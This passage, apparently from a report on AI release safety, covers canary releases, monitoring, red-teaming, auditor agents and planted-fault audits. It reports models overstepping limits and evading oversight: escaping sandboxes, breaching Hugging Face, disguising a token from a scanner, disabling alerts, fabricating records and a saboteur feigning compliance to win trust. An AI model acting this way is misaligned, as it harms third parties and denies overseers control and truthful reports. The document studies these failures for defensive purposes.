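A replay of practical size is unlikely to include very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 10 million messages a day would still contain about 50 failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky prefixes and correcting for it afterwards, as other methods for estimating rare events do.

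Privacy rules also limit the sample. The ChatGPT study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and API traffic, and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. People may be more likely to use temporary chats for sensitive questions, and the replay would miss any failures that occur mainly in those chats.

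Usage changes with the seasons, the news and what people learn a model can do. The researchers found that the typical failure rate varied more from week to week under one version than between that version and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. They sampled conversations from the old version's whole period of use, but now think that sampling only the latest ones may give better forecasts.

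Even recent conversations cannot show how people will use a feature that the old version lacked. If the new version can send email, the developer can add the email tool to the replay, but the users in those conversations had no reason to ask the old version to send one. Replays can also miss new attacks, because someone who spent ten messages trying to break the old version was responding to its refusals, and the new version may have different weaknesses.

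Finally, each replay tests only one response. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' forecasts, so one response may be enough to estimate the rates of the behaviours they tracked. Other failures develop over a conversation. In one of Sheahan's cases, the model ended eight messages in a row with the same needless offer to continue, which would have looked harmless in any single message. In a replay, the new version writes only one message, after a history written by the old version, so the replay cannot show whether the new version would repeat a habit until it became a problem.

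## Releasing to a few users first and watching

Replaying old conversations shows what a new version would write next, but only live use shows how people respond and what they do with the answer. Developers have four common ways to limit live use at first, which differ mainly in who sees the new version's answers.

| Method | Who sees the new version's answers | What it adds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
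| Shadow run | No users: the new version answers copies of live requests, and users see only the old version's answers | Today's requests, including new kinds of use | Nobody reacts to the answers |
| A/B test | A random group, compared with a random group on the old version | Which version does better on a chosen measure | Whatever the measure leaves out |
| Canary release | A small random share of users for a limited time, with a way to withdraw the version | Whether the version does visible damage in live use | Rare and slow harms |
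| Staged access | Selected groups in turn, such as employees, then trusted organisations, then the public | Behaviour in real work, among users the developer knows | Early groups differ from later ones |

A shadow run resembles deployment simulation, except that it uses requests as they arrive. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance on keeping large online services running, calls this "traffic teeing" and warns that it is a poor test of systems whose behaviour depends on earlier events, because the two versions can influence each other. An AI agent with tools is such a system. If both versions could send email, the recipient would get two messages. Simulated tools prevent this but raise the same doubts about realism as a replay does.

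A/B tests and canary releases both use randomly chosen users. Developers run an A/B test to pick the version that scores better on some measure, as the flattering GPT-4o update did, but they run a canary release to look for signs of damage.

Staged access suits models that are dangerous if misused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools and access, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A random 1% of users could include criminals, so a developer has good reason to start with organisations it has checked.

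### How a canary release works

Google calls the part of a service that receives the change the canary and the rest the control. In its worked example, a faulty new version fails on 20% of requests. If only 5% of the traffic goes to that version, the overall error rate is 1%, compared with 20% if everyone received it at once. Engineers could easily mistake that 1% for ordinary noise, so the monitoring has to report the canary and the control separately.

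For the chat assistant, the developer might start by giving the new version to 1% of users, chosen at random, and keeping each of them on it throughout. It would compare them with users of the old version over the same days. Google considers it risky to compare the periods before and after a release, because use changes with time. After a Monday release, for example, the developer would be comparing a working day with a weekend.

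The developer then chooses the signals to watch. Google recommends a dozen at most, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, because operators start to ignore a canary that raises too many false alarms. For a web service, the best signals are error codes and slow responses. These are much less useful for a language model, which can give a user a recipe for a poison without returning an error or responding slowly. The developer needs reports from users, records of what agents did with their tools, and graders that read conversations.

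The team should set the stopping rule before the canary starts. For example, one confirmed case of grave harm might end the canary, while more common failures might end it only if their rate exceeds the control's by a set margin. If the team checks at five evenly spaced points and tests at the usual 5% level each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. The betting test that Richter and colleagues designed avoids this because its limit on false alarms holds however often the team checks. The rule also needs a minimum number of conversations, so that a first hour without failures does not count as a pass.

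If the rule stops the canary, the developer rolls its users back to the old version, which must still be running. The developer also has to deal with what the new version left behind, such as saved memories, scheduled tasks and half-finished jobs.

If the canary passes, the developer enlarges it in stages. Google suggests using the smallest stage to look for clear faults such as crashes, and later stages for signals that need more traffic. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation app Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. That estimate is for ordinary software, where many failures show up in error counts.

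### What a week at 1% can detect

With 10 million conversations a day, 1% of the traffic for a week is 700,000 conversations, which is 350 times the number of prompts in the suite. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations should happen about seven times. If the monitoring catches half of all failures, it should catch 3.5 of these on average, and the chance of catching none is e^(−3.5), or 3%.

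The table gives the same calculation for other canaries, again with monitoring that catches half of all failures.

| Canary | Conversations | Expected failures at one in 100,000 | Failure rate with a 95% chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for a day | 100,000 | 1 | one in 17,000 |
| 1% for a week | 700,000 | 7 | one in 117,000 |
| 10% for a week | 7 million | 70 | one in 1.2 million |

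A week at 1% with no detections is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to one in 117,000, or about 86 failures a day after full release. These figures also depend on the estimate that the monitoring catches half of failures, which the developer can check by planting known failures among the conversations and counting how many the monitoring finds.

Finding out whether the new version fails more often than the old one takes longer. Detecting a doubling from one failure in 100,000 conversations requires 2.35 million conversations per version, which would take more than 23 days with 1% of traffic. If the developer uses all the remaining traffic as the control, it can measure the old version's failure rate much more precisely, and the canary needs only about 1.6 million conversations, or 16 days. But if the monitoring catches half the failures, the canary needs 32 days. A team that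 releases weekly cannot wait that long, and Google advises against running two canaries at once.

Raising the share to 10% would cut the 32 days to a little over three, but users would encounter about as many failures because the test needs about the same number of conversations either way. If the failure rate has doubled, about 65 of those conversations will contain the failure by the time the comparison has 80% power. A small share is useful because it limits the damage from gross faults while people work out what is happening.

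These figures treat conversations as independent, but some failures depend on the user. Suppose the assistant has 5 million users, so the 1% canary includes 50,000. If a failure affects only one user in 100,000, perhaps because of something unusual in their saved memories, there is a 61% chance that the canary includes none of the affected users. Running the canary for longer with the same users would not change that chance.

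### What a canary misses or makes worse

Some harms take longer to appear than any canary release lasts. A user may come to depend on the assistant emotionally over several months, and a week of conversations would show little of that. The developer can keep a small random group on the old version after the full release and compare it with users of the new version for months. But by the time a difference appears, nearly everyone will already have been using the new version.

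The first users may also differ from later users. Random selection makes the canary group resemble the current users, but a new feature can attract people who had no reason to use the service before. Staged access makes the difference larger, particularly when the first group is the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that internal use reflects the company's researchers' workflows and may not predict behaviour elsewhere.

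A canary release may not include any skilled attackers. If 100 users of the service have the skill to find a serious jailbreak, a random 1% of users has a 37% chance of including none of them. Any who are included have a reason to wait until the full release to use a jailbreak, since using it earlier would give the developer a chance to fix it. Low misuse in a canary release is therefore weak evidence about misuse after the full release.

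Users in the canary are also the first to be harmed, usually without having volunteered to be in it. Google counts a canary's failures against an "error budget", the amount of unreliability allowed for a service. This works when a failed request delays the user by a few seconds. Google notes in a footnote that its analysis covers availability and leaves out incidents such as a data leak. Averaging a suicide or a leaked medical record over 10 million conversations doesn't make sense either.

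An agent's actions can affect people outside the canary, including those in the control group. Google warns that a canary's response can change what the same client sends next, and that the next request may go to the control. Two coding agents on different versions could also edit the same files. The new version's mistakes would then raise the old version's failure rate, making the new version look better by comparison than it should. An agent can also do something that no rollback will undo, and two incidents at OpenAI show that this can happen before any customer has the model.

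### Internal use as the first exposure

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave employees limited, monitored access to the model. It failed in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations did not capture, and OpenAI withdrew it from internal use.

One of those failures came in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) and uploaded the results. Earlier models had given up at that point, so the tests they passed had never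 shown what a more persistent model would do.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cited it. Withdrawing the model stopped further uploads, but nothing could make the first one private again. The harm was small but would have been much larger if the upload had contained passwords or customer data.

The second incident, in July 2026, did more damage. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, and they were running with reduced safeguards to allow full testing of cyber risks. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people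 worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* adds that the material on Hugging Face included the answers to the test.

To elicit a model's capabilities well, testers must remove its refusals and give it powerful tools, which makes the test itself more dangerous. In the Hugging Face incident, containment failed during a test. No canary or staged release could have prevented this, because both begin after testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer, compared the incident to a plane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not on board.

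*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes other incidents that OpenAI made public in September, the earliest from the previous October. On two occasions, models uploaded material to public file-hosting services without asking the user. In another case, models used an internal software repository to exchange messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI now promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, with a longer process for complex ones. Transformer estimates that OpenAI had taken at least ten weeks to disclose the GitHub upload. An outsider who is told that an internal trial found no problems should therefore ask how recent the trial is and whether any investigations are still open.

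#### Rules for the internal stage

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model whose dangerous abilities reach the "High" level. At the "Critical" level, it requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, so the rule also covers internal use. But a developer has to test a model to learn how dangerous it is, and the Hugging Face incident happened during such a test. Containment therefore has to be strong enough for the worst plausible result before anyone knows the actual one.

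annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a compulsory wait. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, then use that model only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90. This would give testers time before thousands of employees began to rely on the model. It would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because testing is the one use that the wait allows.

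OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages:

- During research, the developer contains the model in sandboxes.
- During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely while employees use it.
- During external deployment, it guards against misuse and misalignment at scale.

The second stage has far fewer users than the third, but the model may have more access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy, employees can let a model use the wider internet and the company's chat, code and internal infrastructure. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of exposure. A developer also needs to count the systems the model can change and the people outside the company those changes could affect.

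### Monitoring and the ability to stop

How well a limited release reveals failures depends on how well it is monitored. In October 2026, OpenAI described a layered monitoring system. Business Today reports that the first layer looks for patterns in a model's internal activity, the next examines its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents can then read the full record and decide whether to alert a person. This reserves the resource-intensive checks for suspicious cases, but a failure that the first layer misses may never reach them. Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI* says that OpenAI therefore also passes on a random sample of the activity that the first layer did not flag.

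Longer records matter because each step of a harmful task can look harmless. In one case, OpenAI's long-horizon model disguised an access token (a kind of password) so that a scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. Checking customers' requests one at a time has the same weakness. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a system for customers who do not allow Anthropic to keep their conversations. The old safeguards checked each request separately, while the new ones look for patterns across requests held in storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's staff cannot read these conversations, so the company depends on automated flags and on security teams that it does not employ.

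OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident and knew what the replay contained. Diario TI found no published independent validation, and notes that OpenAI had not been running its misalignment monitors in the tests where the incident began.

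A case from September is stronger evidence, because nobody knew in advance what the model would do. A model in training got past its network restrictions and reached the live internet. According to Business Today, monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

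A canary receiving 1% of the example service's traffic would start roughly 70 conversations a minute, or about 1,250 in the 18 minutes between a fault and the first human review. After a full release, the same delay would cover about 125,000 conversations. The canary therefore limits the harm from a fault that affects one user after another, but it doesn't protect against a single agent that can delete a database in 20 seconds. That risk calls for limits on what the agent can do without approval.

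Agents can also interfere with monitoring. OpenAI reports that a user told one agent not to send messages in the company's chat, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Alerts can therefore fall during a limited release because there are fewer failures or because there is less monitoring, so the developer should check that test alerts still get through. OpenAI also points out that safeguards that block bad actions limit what it can learn about how the model would act without them. A release report should count blocked attempts separately from harm that occurred.

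Before restoring access to the long-horizon model, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which it had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model ran a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a shared machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. This is minor if severity is rated by outcome, but a rule for stopping a canary release should count what would have happened if the command had worked.

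OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. It does not give the number of tasks in that period, so outsiders cannot use this to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

### Models that go on learning after release

Rollback and version comparisons both assume that a version stays the same until the developer changes it. Some researchers are working on continual learning, in which a model adjusts its own weights as it serves users. This differs from a memory feature, which stores text for the model to read and lets the developer delete an entry that causes trouble. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that a safety test of a continually learning model describes something that soon no longer exists. The essay also says that, as of January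 2026, continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably still far off.

The essay's example is a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. The assistant gradually learns that giving in satisfies users, so it refuses less often, though nobody has attacked it or decided to change it.

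A canary release would help little with a model that keeps changing after it passes. Suppose the model's failure rate rises by 1% of its current value each day. The rate would double in 70 days and be six times as high after 180, but comparing each day's model with the previous day's would miss the rise, just as comparing successive versions misses slow drift. If every customer's copy learns separately, the developer has thousands of models to test, and a random sample of users no longer represents a single version.

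The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the state that passed the tests, and re-testing it automatically when it reaches that limit. It also proposes logging what the model learned and keeping the parts that learn separate from the parts that hold its safety training. It describes none of these as fully developed. The drift limit needs a measure of distance, and the one Richter and colleagues used in their test could work for any behaviour that a program can score. But the tests must run on a copy that does not learn from them, or the model may learn to pass the tests instead of behaving safely.

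A developer can store a copy of the weights every day and return to the last one that passed. Rolling back discards everything the model has learned since, including users' legitimate corrections. The longer the harmful change went unnoticed, the more learning the rollback discards, which gives the developer a reason to put it off.

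## Red-teaming that continues after release

Monitoring can find a failure only after someone has run into it. Red-teamers search for failures by trying something, reading the model's answer and deciding what to try next. A regression suite gives every version the same prompts, regardless of how the model answers. If the model refuses, a red-teamer can try something else and may find a weakness that the suite doesn't test for.

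Red-teaming is worth continuing after release because developers add tools and rewrite system prompts, users bring new tasks, and better auditors become available. A failure found in the third month can still lead to a new filter or a withdrawal, and it becomes a test for the next version.

Human teams cannot search widely enough. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes existing red-teaming as a bottleneck and reports that the company's latest models have saturated the common robustness tests: they score too well for the tests to show much further progress. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. It reads each response, drops failed attempts and pursues the ones that work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026).

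### From a finding to a test case

Suppose the new version of the chat assistant can send email, and the developer wants to know whether it sends messages that nobody asked for. An auditor agent invents an office with a mailbox and a busy manager. It makes 300 attempts, changing the situation in response to the assistant's actions. A grader flags 45 of the conversations. A staff member reads all 45 and confirms 12 failures. In the other 33, the manager had asked for the message or the assistant had only written a draft.

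The developer cannot add these 12 conversations to the suite unchanged, because the auditor wrote each message in reply to the assistant's last answer, and another version would answer differently. Instead, the developer cuts each conversation off just before the failure, removes anything not needed to cause it, and has the model write the next step 50 times. If the assistant sends the unwanted email in 30 of the 50 runs, the case can go into the suite. If it sends the email only once, the case needs more runs per version, because a model that fails one time in 50 has a 36% chance of passing all 50 runs.

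OpenAI does much the same. When an audit exposes a gap in its test suite, OpenAI validates the finding and turns it into a static eval, which it uses to compare models and test fixes.

The developer has to keep some of the new cases out of training, because a better score on cases the model was trained on does not show that the repair works more generally. The developer should hold back whole situations, since a model trained on 20 wordings of one email thread will probably handle five other wordings of the same thread. Anthropic took this precaution when it had Claude devise fixes for ten alignment failures in other models. It tested the fixes on evaluations that Claude had not seen during the work, and the best fixes also worked on those evaluations.

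### What auditor agents have found

OpenAI gives its auditor agents a lot of computing power to change tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. In these audits, models used other people's credentials to complete tasks and removed validation checks that blocked them. They also tried to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data and fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

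Most of these failures began when the agent met an obstacle. A fixed task that goes smoothly would not reveal them, but an auditor can keep adding obstacles until the agent gets round one improperly. OpenAI can then use the same situations to check whether its safeguards would detect and contain the behaviour. Its account does not give the number of attempts, so the findings show that these failures happen but not how often.

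More is publicly known about Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open tool for such audits. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a scenario in ordinary language. An auditor model then plays the user, invents tools and their output, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools.

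In its first published run, which used 111 seed instructions on 14 models, Petri elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with misuse. Some models also reported their fictional employers to outsiders. When researchers varied the scenarios, models sometimes reported even harmless acts, such as dumping clean water in the ocean, apparently responding in part to narrative patterns in the scenario.

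Long conversations can also expose failures that a test of the first reply would miss. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used an auditing agent on four OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's. When a simulated user described apparently delusional beliefs, the models generally pushed back at first and suggested getting help, but in the worst cases they became encouraging after a few more messages.

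*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool to Petri that measures one behaviour at a time instead of searching broadly. The tool takes a description of a behaviour, generates scenarios that might bring it out, runs them and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. To check the tool, the researchers used system prompts to give models ten odd habits, and Bloom distinguished nine of the altered models from the originals. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model showed about as often. But Bloom was given a description of each habit, so the test does not show that it could find an unknown one.

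Both tools normally simulate the model's surroundings. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* instead audits models inside real coding-agent software, with the system prompt and tools that users get, so the audit is closer to the shipped product.

### Audits of models with planted faults

When an audit finds nothing, the developer needs to know how likely it was to find a fault if there was one. Researchers measure this by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them.

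In 2025, Anthropic tested an investigator agent on a model trained to pursue a secret goal. The agent found the goal in only 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent, built for broad red-teaming, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

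In *AuditBench*, the largest test so far, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only praise to researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the copies not to admit to the behaviour. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then questioned each copy and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

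The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the copy to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The hardest copies had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then penalised in training for confessing to it. The agent's success rate on these copies averaged 22.2% across the tools.

The investigator here knew there was a fault to find and had ten guesses, at least nine of which could be wrong without penalty. A release audit would be harder in those respects, but a stronger agent with more than the 25,000 tokens allowed here might do better.

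Several audits failed even though the agent could have obtained the evidence it needed. One tool let the agent have the copy continue plain text, but in two thirds of the runs that offered this tool, the agent never tried it. In one case, a copy grew more and more peppy as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy even though it had summaries that described the behaviour directly.

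Extra evidence could also distract the agent. With summaries from Petri, it found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the copy about a third as often, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri. Petri's standard scenarios were largely about high-stakes sabotage, so they drew attention away from the planted fault.

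#### A rehearsal of a real release audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releases. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An auditor agent produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher who normally does this job then had two hours to label the five models and got all five right.

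The agent's own report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and even statements of intent, but these didn't stand out in the averages because all five models misbehaved in various minor ways. The researcher found those two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Anyone comparing two versions should therefore read the worst transcripts from each as well as compare the averages. Treutlein and colleagues note that the scores alone would have exposed the saboteurs if the harmless versions had been as well behaved as Anthropic's released models.

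With only five models, random guessing would label them all correctly one time in 32. Catching all three saboteurs is also consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

### Why a count of findings is not a failure rate

If an auditor makes 2,000 attempts and gets 40 confirmed failures, that auditor's success rate with those scenarios is 2%. This does not estimate how often users' conversations go wrong, because the auditor was trying to cause failures. Bowman and colleagues call the absolute scores in their audit meaningless because the scores depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 seed prompts. Doubling the number of scenarios about flattery would probably raise the average flattery score even if the model stayed the same.

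Comparing the number of faults found in two versions can also mislead if the auditing tool has improved. Suppose the old version has ten kinds of fault and the auditor has a 35.5% chance of finding each, the success rate with ordinary chat in *AuditBench*. The auditor will find 3.6 on average. The new version has only six, but the auditor now has the better tool and a 58.0% chance of finding each, so it will find 3.5 on average. The counts are almost equal, although the new version has 40% fewer kinds of fault.

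Less obvious changes matter too. In one of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, most auditor models scored a planted habit about 6 points out of 10 apart from normal behaviour, but GPT-5 scored them only 1 point apart. Changing how hard the auditor reasoned could also change how the tested models ranked. Anthropic researchers rewrote scenarios for *Petri 2.0* (2026) to make them harder to recognise as tests, partly by making opportunities to misbehave less prominent. Several models then took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, probably because they missed some of the opportunities.

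For a fair comparison, the auditor, scenarios, tools, number of attempts, judge and level of access must be the same for both versions. If a better auditor becomes available, the developer can run it on the old version too. Bowman and colleagues could not read the OpenAI models' private reasoning and had more experience with their own company's models, so they did not attempt precise comparisons between the two companies' models.

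#### Auditors that miss the same things

An auditor from the same family as the tested model may miss the same problems that model misses. In Petri's first published run, GPT-5 as a judge rated three OpenAI models less misaligned than the other judges did, but its ratings of other companies' models mostly matched theirs. Anthropic calls this slight evidence of bias.

Two auditors that each miss 30% of faults will together miss 9% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same faults. A developer can measure this overlap by planting the same faults for both and comparing which ones each misses. Using models from several companies helps, as Anthropic did with five in that first run, but they may have learned similar habits from similar data. The auditor may also be faulty. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones, and Treutlein and colleagues' experiment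 addresses the possibility that those models sabotage such work.

### When to stop looking

A red team can always make another attempt, so the developer needs a way to judge when the search is finding too little to justify continuing. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) adapts a method from ecology to *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds generated inputs to software to find errors. An ecologist who keeps catching insects whose species have been seen only once has probably not found most of the species. Böhme treats the different ways software responds to inputs as species.

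The method uses the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes. Suppose a red-team has 200 confirmed findings and has sorted them into kinds, and 14 of them are of a kind seen only once. The estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is

14/200 = 7%

This works because exactly those 14 findings would each have been new to someone who had only the other 199. Let pᵢ be the probability that a finding is of kind i. After n findings, the chance that the next one is new is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all kinds. The expected number of kinds seen once, divided by n, is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same.

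The 7% is a share of further findings, not of further attempts. If one attempt in 50 produces a finding, another 1,000 attempts should yield about 20 findings, one or two of them of a new kind. A count of 14 can easily be off by four by chance, so the true figure could well be 5% or 9%.

Testers can also use the estimate when a search finds no failures, if they sort everything the model does into kinds, including harmless behaviour. A first failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of seeing a failure is no higher than the chance of seeing a new kind. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error.

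All this assumes that findings are random draws from a fixed set of probabilities, which isn't true when red-teamers pursue whatever works. If an auditor finds one weakness and produces 100 variations on it, few kinds of weakness will appear only once, and the search will look nearly complete even though it has covered very little. Running separate sessions from randomly chosen scenarios, and counting only the first finding from each, gives a better sample. Even then, the estimate applies only to that auditor, those scenarios and that version of the model. It also doesn't account for severity, so one of the remaining kinds could be worse than everything found so far.

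The developer can turn the estimate into a stopping rule by adding costs. If 7% of findings are of a new kind, it takes about 14 findings on average to get one. If each finding costs $500 in computing and staff time, a new kind costs about $7,000 at that rate and $100,000 at 0.5%. The developer should set a limit on the cost per new kind before the search begins, and restart the count when the model, its tools or the auditor changes.

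Staff time can be the larger part of the cost. Automation makes tests quicker to set up. One evaluation that had taken Anthropic more than an afternoon to build took about 15 minutes with Petri. But somebody still has to confirm the results. A standard run of Petri 2.0, with 181 seed instructions and two auditors, produces 362 conversations per model. Weekly runs would produce about 18,800 a year. Reading the most suspicious 5%, at an hour per transcript, would take a person about 940 hours, or more than half a working year, for each version in use.

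### Models that can conceal a fault

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argues that current alignment assessments are weak evidence against misalignment in a model that can conceal it. In a hypothetical example, a developer thinks a new version has a 90% chance of being safe, a 5% chance of being openly misaligned and a 5% chance of being misaligned and able to hide it. Its audit catches 90% of the open cases and 10% of the hidden ones, and never flags a safe model. After a clean audit, the probability of open misalignment falls from 5% to about 0.5%, but the probability of hidden misalignment falls only to about 4.7%.

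Anthropic's rehearsal does not establish the second detection rate, because the saboteurs were not trained to hide. One of them still showed what concealment might look like. When a supposed employee demanded an unauthorised release of another model, the saboteur considered in its written reasoning whether the request was a test, and reasoned that refusing could earn it trust for later sabotage. It refused, as a safe model would, so only the written reasoning in that conversation showed that it was a saboteur.

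Audits can still catch a model that usually hides its aims, because an auditor needs only one slip. If a model slips in one conversation in 1,000, an audit of 2,100 conversations has an 88% chance of including at least one slip, though someone still has to notice it. The rehearsal found examples of sabotage even for models that committed flagrant sabotage in less than 1% of cases when tested on recordings of customers' coding work. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that their audit would catch an overt saboteur among current Claude models, but that is useful evidence for models that cannot yet hide their aims reliably.

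*AuditBench* goes further, because its copies had learned not to confess, and the investigator still identified some of the hardest ones. But a copy that denies flattering users can still be caught doing it, whereas a more capable model might stop whenever it suspected an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than faults that develop more diffusely. Treutlein and colleagues propose harder practice audits, with saboteur models that do subtly poor work, hide their aims or behave well when they recognise a test.
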